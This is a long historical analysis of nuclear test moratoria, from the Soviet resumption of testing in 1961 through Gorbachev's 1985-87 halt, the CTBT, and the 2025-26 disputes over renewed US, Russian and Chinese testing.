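Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in early June. Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to West Berlin. He also said he would begin testing when the United States did. Back in Washington on 6 June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible", according to a record printed with the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Vienna meetings.

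In late July Kennedy decided to prepare for tests, which would take place no earlier than 1962. A scientific panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had just told him that there was no urgent technical need to test. Americans favoured testing by two to one in a Gallup poll that month, according to the JFK Library. In early August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", although opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

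Khrushchev also had reason to want the other side to resume testing first. He told McCloy that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions to build it. He had told them that the Americans might start testing "and thereby help us". He said that weapons designers were pressing him to resume and that Western threats over Berlin were strengthening their case. He said he had resisted "for the time being" and called resumption "a question of the future".

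Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who led much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb work, described a different sequence in his memoirs. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* recounts that Khrushchev called a special meeting at the Kremlin in July and announced that he had decided to end the moratorium. Historians usually date the meeting to 10 July, sixteen days before the conversation with McCloy. Only Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev was furious and, according to sakharov.space, said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

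If Sakharov remembered correctly, Khrushchev misled McCloy about a decision he had already made. Khrushchev could still have cancelled the tests, so "let's see how things go" may not have been entirely false. Sakharov wrote years later, when he opposed the Soviet government, but he had worked on the test series and was well placed to know when it began.

The Berlin crisis probably affected when the Soviet Union resumed testing more than whether it wanted to. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) listed technical needs that had grown during the halt, including work on antimissile defences, very large weapons and lighter warheads. It described these needs as a major and increasingly important factor. Khrushchev had complained to McCloy about the same backlog of untested designs. A long halt can thus become harder to keep, even as it grows more familiar,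 because laboratories keep inventing things they cannot test.

### The Soviet tests and the American reply

The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume testing. It blamed the threatening attitude of the United States and its allies over Berlin, according to *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening records that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand and that the White House replied about two hours later. The next day the White House called the Soviet decision "atomic blackmail", according to the American Presidency Project's *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961).

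The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. American acoustic sensors picked up the explosion almost immediately, and analysts guessed that its yield was about 150 kilotons. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere that each side would monitor with its own instruments, without international inspectors. At Geneva the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, answered by reading out his government's statement of 30 August, according to a chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

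On 5 September, after learning of a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered American underground tests without waiting for Khrushchev's formal refusal, which came on 9 September. He later told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that he was unsure whether he had been right, but asked what choice he had when the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times".

The first American test took place on 15 September. Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. McDonnell cites historians who found that the test series had limited scientific use because the laboratories had assembled it quickly and without enough instruments.

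Meanwhile, according to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Soviet tests would allow his country to make a 100-megaton bomb. He also argued for parity in the number of explosions, as his government had in 1958. On 30 October, contrary to a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, the Soviet Union exploded a device of about 50 megatons, which Sakharov had helped to design. It was the most powerful explosion people had ever produced, and its flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away.

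Published counts of the Soviet series range from the JFK Library's 31 tests in three months to nearly 60 in later Russian lists. According to Burr and Montford, the three original nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests of all kinds in 1961 and 1962.

The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Its test organisation had run down, and preparing the weapons, the measuring equipment and the Pacific test area took a large effort. But some of the delay was Kennedy's choice. He authorised preparations in the autumn, put off a final decision for months, and joined Macmillan in a last appeal to Moscow in April.

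Almost all of the delay was in the response, since detection took hours at most. The United States kept its lead despite the delay. When Kennedy met Macmillan in Bermuda in December 1961, British and American experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but could lose it within two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. The Soviet resumption was a breakout, but the American lead was large enough to allow a slow response.

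American officials then looked for a way to prevent this from happening again. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether a treaty could forbid secret preparations for tests. His colleagues thought that no provision they could add would do so, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The only protection available was for the United States to be ready to test too.

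### Bad faith, a lapsed promise or weak verification

Kennedy believed that the Soviet Union had deceived him by preparing to test while it was still negotiating. Khrushchev's conversation with McCloy is strong evidence for this, especially if Khrushchev had already given the order to test. But American intelligence never found a secret Soviet test during the halt, and the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing before the first explosion. Kennedy's own advisers had spent the summer working out how to leave the talks without taking the blame. Their preparations were less advanced and they had not deceived Khrushchev so directly, but they too expected to test.

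The Soviet promise of August 1959 did not lapse when the United States declared itself free to resume testing that December. One can argue that in 1961 the Soviet Union was only using a freedom its rival had claimed for twenty months, but that assumes the two commitments formed a single bargain, and they did not. The Soviet promise had no expiry date and depended only on the Western powers not resuming tests. Neither the United States nor Britain had openly resumed. Of the publicly known tests, only the French ones could have met the condition, and Khrushchev gave Berlin as his main reason for resuming.

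Many governments expected whichever of the two powers tested first to defend itself, whatever the exact terms of its promises. India had said in a memorandum of 28 July that any state that resumed testing would be primarily responsible for the consequences. The day after the Soviet announcement, Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, proposed asking Nehru whether India still thought so.

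McDonnell treats verification as the most important factor. In his account, the United States entered the halt believing it could easily detect cheating, lost that belief in early 1959, and then demanded more inspection than Moscow would accept. This explains well why the talks failed and why support for the halt weakened in Washington, but not why the Soviet Union left first. The Soviet government was the one resisting inspection. More inspectors would not have prevented its test of 1 September, because it resumed testing in the atmosphere, where American instruments were bound to detect the explosions anyway.

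Better verification might have helped indirectly by making a treaty possible before 1961, which would have made it politically harder to resume testing. Without a treaty, the moratorium lasted only as long as both leaders thought the disadvantages of resuming outweighed the benefits. By July 1961 Khrushchev no longer thought so, and Kennedy was close to the same conclusion.

### Kennedy's pledge of 1963 and the treaty that followed

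The Geneva talks ended in January 1962 after 353 meetings, by TIME's count. New research that year showed that the American earthquake count was wrong, but the two sides still could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five.

The United States made another conditional promise on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy announced at American University that it would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He said this was no substitute for a treaty but might help achieve one. Unlike the 1958 offer, the promise had no end date, and it covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

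The pledge also required the United States to give up little in the short term. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, the announcement was made partly because American officials expected a new Soviet series soon and could not be ready for one of their own until the summer of 1964. If the Soviet Union tested, Kennedy would be free to follow once his preparations were complete, and Khrushchev would take the blame.

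On 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a possible violation, a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. According to the State Department's summary of the letters, Macmillan's reply dealt partly with how to limit the damage if the news leaked. It is unclear whether either event was an atmospheric explosion, the only kind that would have met Kennedy's condition.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, a limited ban he had rejected several times before. Negotiators in Moscow completed the text in twelve days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It permitted underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, so it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events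 endangered its supreme interests.

France and China refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980, and France carried out about fifty atmospheric tests in the Pacific. A test by either country could have released the United States from Kennedy's June pledge as worded. To withdraw from the treaty, the United States had to decide that the tests threatened its supreme interests and then give formal notice, which it never did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere but made underground tests routine.

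The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. The government also promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the treaty failed. Sandia National Laboratories converted three aircraft into flying laboratories, and Air Force crews and scientists rehearsed test missions.

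Soviet officials may have seen these safeguards as unfair. The August memorandum refers to notes suggesting that Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, might have told the Soviets that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless they overdid theirs. If he had, its author wrote, they must now regard the safeguards "as a low blow". The readiness programme ran until 1975, when few people in Washington still expected the treaty to collapse.

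## The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987, which the United States did not join

For more than two decades after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, neither superpower suspended its underground tests. In June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan to propose that both countries stop. On 29 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop on its own, starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States refrained from nuclear explosions. The Soviet mission passed his statement to the United Nations in Safronchuk's *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985).

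For the first five months, the Soviet Union would not test, whatever the Americans did. Earlier Soviet statements had left it unclear whether a halt would depend on other countries. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington group, had urged Moscow to stop testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that the official news agency TASS seemed to describe an unconditional halt, but that the Soviet reply to the group said only that one "could" take effect if other nuclear powers accepted it.

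### Nineteen months of extensions

Gorbachev changed the terms several times:

| Announced | How long the Soviet halt would last |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | To 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped |
| January 1986 | To 31 March 1986 |
| March 1986 | Past 31 March, until the next American test |
| May 1986 | To 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | To 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | Into 1987, until the next American test |

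In March 1986, the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the United States did not, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested in April, which released the Soviet Union from its promise. Gorbachev renewed the halt anyway on 14 May, in a televised speech about the Chernobyl accident. By August he was complaining that the Americans had exploded 18 devices in the moratorium's first year, three of them unannounced.

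In December 1986 the Soviet government finally set a condition for resuming tests that it intended to act on. Vladimir Petrovsky, a deputy foreign minister, told a press conference that Soviet testing would resume in 1987 if the United States tested again (recording in the Digital Commonwealth archive). The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February. Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests during the 19 months of Soviet restraint.

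### Why Washington refused

Reagan declined to join mainly because he wanted to keep testing. Since 1981 his administration had been building new bombers, missiles and submarine-launched weapons. In a December 1985 directive he concluded that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". A year later an American spokesman quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the same reason, adding that tests kept the weapons safe and reliable.

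Reagan also argued that the Soviet Union had stopped testing at a convenient moment. He told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Eisenhower had made much the same complaint in 1958. Reagan's had some basis. Bidgood and Revill report that some American policymakers believed Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the halt, and that the Soviet weapons programme had slowed while the American one was fully under way. But the moratorium lasted nineteen months, and a completed test series explains a pause that long much less well than it would explain a pause of five months.

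Some officials suspected that the moratorium's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence plan. A Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 gives this some support, since it describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

US officials also worried that the Soviets would cheat. Jack Matlock, later Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many officials remembered how Khrushchev had ended the earlier moratorium and were determined "never to be taken in again". Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, a memoir of the physicist Frank von Hippel's arms control work, write that officials suggested the Soviets might be carrying out small tests in Kazakhstan. On 1 August 1986, instruments detected a disturbance near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where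 earthquakes are rare. It could not be identified from regional data, but according to Smith, in *Geosciences*, recordings from more distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake.

The way Gorbachev made the offer did not help its chances. He wrote privately to Reagan on 28 July and went public the next day, which Matlock considered typical of Soviet practice when Moscow expected no agreement. The White House, also concerned with publicity, hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada and told reporters about it just before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. The following April, according to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress why, if his proposals were propaganda, the United States did not "catch Gorbachev at his word".

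The wish to keep testing was probably the decisive US objection, because it would have applied even to a halt that inspectors could verify perfectly. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, but Reagan's directive implies that he preferred both countries testing to neither testing. If so, neither Gorbachev's threat to resume testing nor better seismometers could have persuaded him to join the moratorium.

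### What the halt cost in Moscow

The Soviet armed forces had little chance to attack the moratorium in public, so the best evidence of unease is what its defenders conceded. Analyses by the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on Gorbachev's speeches, record such concessions. In June 1986 Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's spokesman on arms control, said that the political benefits outweighed the "military or economic damage", but that a side that keeps testing gains new information continuously, while the side that has stopped "falls significantly behind". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, called the halt "a risky step" that weakened Soviet defences to some extent. The commentator Aleksandr Bovin praised the May extension on television, then said he was not very sure "our military comrades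 are happy about it".

When Gorbachev extended the halt in August, he said that Soviet citizens had written to ask whether their country was becoming less secure while explosions continued in Nevada, and he called their alarm justified. The next day, party leaders called in media and propaganda officials and told them how to present the decision. Because most of the leaders at the meeting dealt with domestic affairs, the American analysts inferred that Gorbachev was worried about opinion at home. They still judged that his government thought the political benefits were worth the military risk.

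### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the two governments argued about cheating, a group of scientists set out to detect it. In October 1985 von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that a credible outside party might check that the Soviet Union was not testing. Von Hippel found three candidates. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the halt, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

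On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) dates the first station in Kazakhstan to 9 July. Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, strongly opposed letting foreigners in. Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there.

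Opponents of a test ban had warned that a country could cheat by waiting for an earthquake and setting off a bomb while the ground was shaking. The scientists addressed this by monitoring higher frequencies, where the signal from a distant earthquake fades but that of a nearby explosion does not. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran reproduce a Norwegian recording from September 1979 that shows only an earthquake at low frequencies but a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan at higher ones. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording of this kind at a meeting of scientists in Moscow in July 1986.

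According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the finished stations would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site, about a thousand times smaller than the five kilotons the Geneva experts had discussed in 1958. But their most sensitive instruments, which went into boreholes about 100 metres deep, were not due to be installed until January 1987, a month before the halt ended. Until then the team relied on surface instruments, which recorded earthquakes and no tests but could not show what had happened at the site before July 1986. The stations were also far from Novaya Zemlya.

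The American half of the project went more slowly. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test range only if they also watched an American explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the device it favoured for measuring the size of large tests. The Soviet side refused, and its seismologists did not work in Nevada until 1988.

### The votes in Congress

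On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for one year. The measure would have banned tests above one kiloton from January 1987 as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The NRDC noted that the House had never before adopted a binding moratorium on testing. It gave its own project much of the credit, because moderates such as Representative Les Aspin thought the stations might signal a real change in the Soviet attitude to verification.

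Negotiators for the House and Senate dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit, so it did not prevent any tests. The claim that the stations swung the vote comes from people who ran the project or helped arrange it. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey, was already campaigning for a test ban when he went to Moscow that May. The stations probably helped most by weakening the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its soil.

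Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran link the House vote to the law of October 1992 that forced the United States to stop testing. Support for a halt lasted in Congress through those six years, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had stopped testing again and then dissolved. Those events changed the debate far more than three seismic stations could.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Soviet and American experts also met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full negotiations on testing. Officials visited each other's test sites in January 1988. In the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. Each side could use CORRTEX, a method of calculating an explosion's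 size from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried beside the bomb, and compare the result with seismic estimates.

The experiment helped both governments ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. That treaty, signed in 1974, limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving the subject and preparing the way for these steps. The sequence fits their account, but Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office. The experiment also served Reagan's aim of verifying the size of permitted explosions, whereas Gorbachev had wanted to end testing.

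### What scholars made of unilateral initiatives

The political scientist Alan Collins saw the moratorium as a case of GRIT, Osgood's plan for repeated conciliatory steps. He argued that Soviet persistence despite American refusal began to break down Western distrust. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph agreed that GRIT had helped end the military confrontation, but objected that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. The moratorium's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of Gorbachev's other actions, including the arms treaties he signed and his reforms at home.

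In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman scored the actions of the United States, the Soviet Union and China towards one another from 1948 to 1989 by how cooperative or hostile they were, and tested statistically whether one government's behaviour predicted another's. They found that the three governments reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) applied a different method to a much larger set of events and found reciprocity between many pairs of countries.

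Any single offer can fail despite these averages, because a government may usually answer friendliness with friendliness and still refuse to give up a weapons programme it values. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, American allies and a few Reagan officials. That was a real gain, but Gorbachev had asked the United States to stop testing too.

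Rose's *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1988) asks when American offers to the Soviet Union had worked. It examines how the two sides bargained, what the Soviet Union stood to gain or lose by reciprocating, and the domestic and international setting. His *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1992) draws lessons from six cases. Gorbachev's offer came from the Soviet side, and he repeated it for a year and a half, but the military disadvantage of reciprocating, one of the factors Rose considered, was the main obstacle in 1985 too.

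Bidgood and Revill reach a similar view by comparing the moratorium with an initiative that drew a response. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with cuts eight days later. They advise governments to make such offers when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their weapons. The US refusal in 1985 fits this advice well. The 1991 exchange supports it less, because Bidgood and Revill admit that it is unclear how much the state of weapons development mattered then, and both governments also wanted to save money.

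Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, gives more weight to the scientists. Using Russian archives and interviews, he concludes that foreign activists and experts at times played a crucial role in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He was arguing against a common view that their influence was negligible and that Reagan's policies ended the Cold War. The archives show that the scientists' ideas reached the Soviet leadership. In February 1987, von Hippel and a colleague spoke with Andrei Sakharov in his apartment, which the KGB had bugged. The KGB sent a transcript to Gorbachev, and someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. Evangelista later gave the transcript to von Hippel.

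It is harder to show that such information changed a decision. The story of Gorbachev's retreat over the stations supports Evangelista's argument, but it comes from Velikhov, who had an interest in telling it. The scientists' influence also depended on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev. They had allies in Congress but nobody as close to Reagan, so they could do more to prolong Soviet restraint than to get the United States to reciprocate.

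## Nuclear test moratoria since 1990 and the threats to end them

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991. In his reply to President Bush's cuts in short-range weapons, he announced that the Soviet Union would not test for a year. He was giving up less than in 1985, because an anti-nuclear movement had already stopped explosions at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan had closed the site in August, and the last Soviet test had taken place on Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. Russia still dates its moratorium to 1990, according to Moskva 24's *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026). When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, took over the promise. He also ordered the staff at Novaya Zemlya to stay ready for two to four tests a year in case the halt ended.

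France followed in April 1992, when President François Mitterrand suspended French tests for the rest of the year. His government said it would decide whether to test in 1993 in light of what the other nuclear powers did. Britain made no separate promise. It tested its weapons in Nevada, so it could continue only as long as the United States allowed testing there.

### The American law of 1992

Congress, rather than the president, stopped American testing. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which took its name from its three sponsors in the Senate, formed part of a spending bill that also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas. Bush objected to the halt but wanted the accelerator, and he signed the bill on 2 October 1992, a month before an election. The United States had carried out its last test nine days earlier. The law set different rules for three periods:

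| Period | What the law allowed |
|---|---|
| To the end of June 1993 | No tests |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15 tests, mostly to make weapons safer, after a report to Congress |
| After 30 September 1996 | No tests, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date" |

The law lifted the prohibition if a foreign state tested after that date. The condition covered allies as well as rivals, and explosions of any size. Congress did not define a nuclear test or name anyone to decide whether one had taken place, and it did not require the United States to test in response.

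Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, could have used the 15 permitted tests, but in a radio address on 3 July he extended the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". If another nation did, he would ask Congress to approve new American tests and tell the Department of Energy to prepare for them. He said more tests might make American weapons somewhat safer, but this was not worth the damage to American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Two days later Yeltsin extended the Russian halt on the condition that the other governments that had declared halts kept to them.

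### Tests that met the conditions

China had not joined the halt. In September 1993 the Clinton administration publicly urged China not to carry out a test it was visibly preparing, but China went ahead on 5 October. The test clearly met the condition Clinton had set three months earlier.

As Clinton had promised, the Department of Energy began preparing for possible tests in 1994, but he ordered none. The White House said the decision to test would depend on what the tests would add to weapon safety, how other countries had responded to the American appeal, how test ban negotiations went, and how testing would affect non-proliferation. Clinton had thus replaced a publicly verifiable condition with a list of considerations that only he could weigh, much as Eisenhower had done in November 1958. He extended the halt for another year in March 1994. In January 1995 he extended it until a test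 ban treaty came into force, provided that governments signed one by September 1996. China tested six more times before that deadline.

Clinton had strong reasons to wait. Talks on the CTBT began in Geneva in January 1994. In the spring of 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to decide whether to make that treaty permanent, and many countries without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return. A test would have weakened the American case at both meetings. Waiting put the United States at little military disadvantage, because it had carried out more than a thousand tests by then and China about 40.

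Mitterrand also left the French halt in place after the Chinese test, although many in his armed forces and the governing coalition wanted to resume testing. In June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end the halt with eight tests in the Pacific, which he said it needed to complete a new warhead and to collect data for simulating explosions on computers. No foreign test had prompted this decision, and the change of president mattered more than the condition France had set in 1992.

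The series provoked riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French goods. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, and dismantled the test site. In August 1995 it had announced that it would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, which made the series easier for other governments to tolerate. The tests arguably met Yeltsin's condition, since he had linked Russia's halt to halts by other governments, including France, but the Russian government did not use them as a reason to test.

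India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998. Under the plain wording of the 1992 law, the first explosion ended the American prohibition on testing, though Congress would still have to fund any test. Clinton imposed sanctions on India and tried to persuade Pakistan not to respond. Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosion. It was the only government in these years to respond to another country's test with its own. Both countries then declared moratoria.

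North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, and no other government tested. An American test would not have weakened North Korea, but it would have freed Russia and China to test, and their weapons worried Washington far more. The same reasoning applied in 1998. Clinton and Congress had written conditions that would let the United States resume testing if any other country tested, but in practice American restraint depended on what two or three rivals did.

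### Why the halt lasted

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is the most obvious explanation for the moratoria. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty comes into force only when 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors at the time of the talks, have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States and China, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999.

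The treaty can explain only part of this restraint. Russia, the United States and Britain had stopped testing at least four years before anyone could sign it, and the United States did not test after the Senate's vote. But the negotiations gave Clinton a reason not to respond to the Chinese and French tests. China stopped testing in July 1996, weeks before it signed, and it is hard to see why it would have stopped then without a treaty. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, records a speaker's estimate of fewer than a dozen tests since then. India and Pakistan have each tested twice and North Korea six times, which makes ten if simultaneous explosions count as one test.

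The treaty also created a worldwide monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not in force. Its designers planned 337 stations and laboratories to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere. The stations record shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was smaller than one kiloton, but seismic stations detected it at once, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from the test site. In the repeated game described earlier, the network shortens the time a cheat can go unanswered, because a country could not expect to keep a series of kiloton-range tests secret for long.

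Computer simulation made nuclear tests less useful. In August 1995 JASON, a panel of physicists that advises the US government, reported that the country could keep confidence in its existing weapons without nuclear tests. Clinton endorsed a complete ban that month. In return, the weapons laboratories got a long-term programme of supercomputers, high-powered lasers and experiments without nuclear yield. Engineers use records of past explosions to check computer models of how warheads age, and the laboratory directors report every year on whether a test has become necessary. Clinton also reserved the right to leave the treaty if the government could no longer vouch for an important type of weapon, regardless of what rivals did.

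Simulation suits countries that have many past tests to check their models against. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, more than half of them American, according to an October speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. China has carried out 45. A halt therefore preserves an American lead, which gives the United States a good reason to maintain it but doesn't explain why China and Russia also refrain from testing. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1961, and Khrushchev resumed testing partly because Soviet laboratories had untested designs.

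China and Russia have probably accepted the American lead because a general resumption of testing would leave them further behind. If China tested alone, it would learn more from each explosion than the United States would, but it could not expect to test alone for long. When every government expects its own test to prompt a series of tests by its rivals, each has much less to gain from cheating and can prefer the halt without trusting the others. The treaty and the monitoring network strengthen this expectation. But the halt is more fragile than a legal ban because it depends on each government believing that its rivals have really stopped.

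### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's order

In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin told his defence ministry and the state nuclear company to be ready to test nuclear weapons. He said Russia would not test first but would test if the United States did. That autumn the Russian parliament voted to withdraw its 2000 ratification of the CTBT, and Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russian officials said they were matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and kept operating its monitoring stations. Withdrawing ratification moved Russia's restraint closer to a promise conditional on the United States not testing.

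On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason but did not say which tests he meant. In the previous days Russia had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither trial involved a nuclear explosion.

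Trump's officials did not settle what he meant by testing on an "equal basis". Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any explosive test, said that the planned American tests would involve "noncritical explosions", The Washington Times (2025) reported. But Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, said the CIA director had confirmed to him that intelligence indicated tests by others above the zero-yield standard (The Washington Times noted that it was unclear which countries he meant). The United States was already conducting missile trials if those were what Trump wanted to match, but if he meant secret explosions, he had announced the end of a 33-year halt based on evidence that the public had not seen.

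Putin replied on 5 November. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended that Russia start preparing for full-scale tests immediately and said Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice. Putin instead asked ministries and intelligence agencies to gather information on American intentions and submit proposals on whether to begin preparations. Russia's position on actual tests was the same as in 2023.

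Russian officials returned to the order in September 2026, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, and some coverage made it look like a new one. The headline of RT's *Захарова* (2026), for example, mentioned Trump's statement on nuclear tests without dating it. In *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova (2026), identified the "direct threat" to the moratorium as Trump's instruction of 29 October 2025. She repeated that Russia would respond if the United States or another participant in the treaty carried out a full-scale test. There is no sign that Trump issued a further order that September. Kimball told a Russian forum on 10 September that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed that the White House was still exploring its options.

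The delay has practical causes too. The US government has long assumed in its plans that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare. Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, also expects substantial opposition from Congress and the public.

### The charge about June 2020

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating body in Geneva, US Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a "yield-producing test" on 22 June 2020. According to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, he added that China was preparing tests with intended yields in the hundreds of tons and had interfered with seismic monitoring to hide earlier ones. American officials later estimated the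 yield of the 2020 explosion at 10 tons.

This public accusation was new. Earlier American reports had raised questions about activity at Russian and Chinese test sites. But the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, points out that the April 2025 report, published almost five years after the alleged test, said officials had found "no new adherence issues". Officials may have obtained better intelligence in the following ten months, or decided to publish what they already had.

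On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary responsible for arms control, gave some of the evidence for the US allegation that China had conducted a nuclear test. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 shock, and that there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. Later that month he gave the conference in Geneva what he called new, declassified details, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that China had "never" engaged in activities that violate the treaty, Newsday reported.

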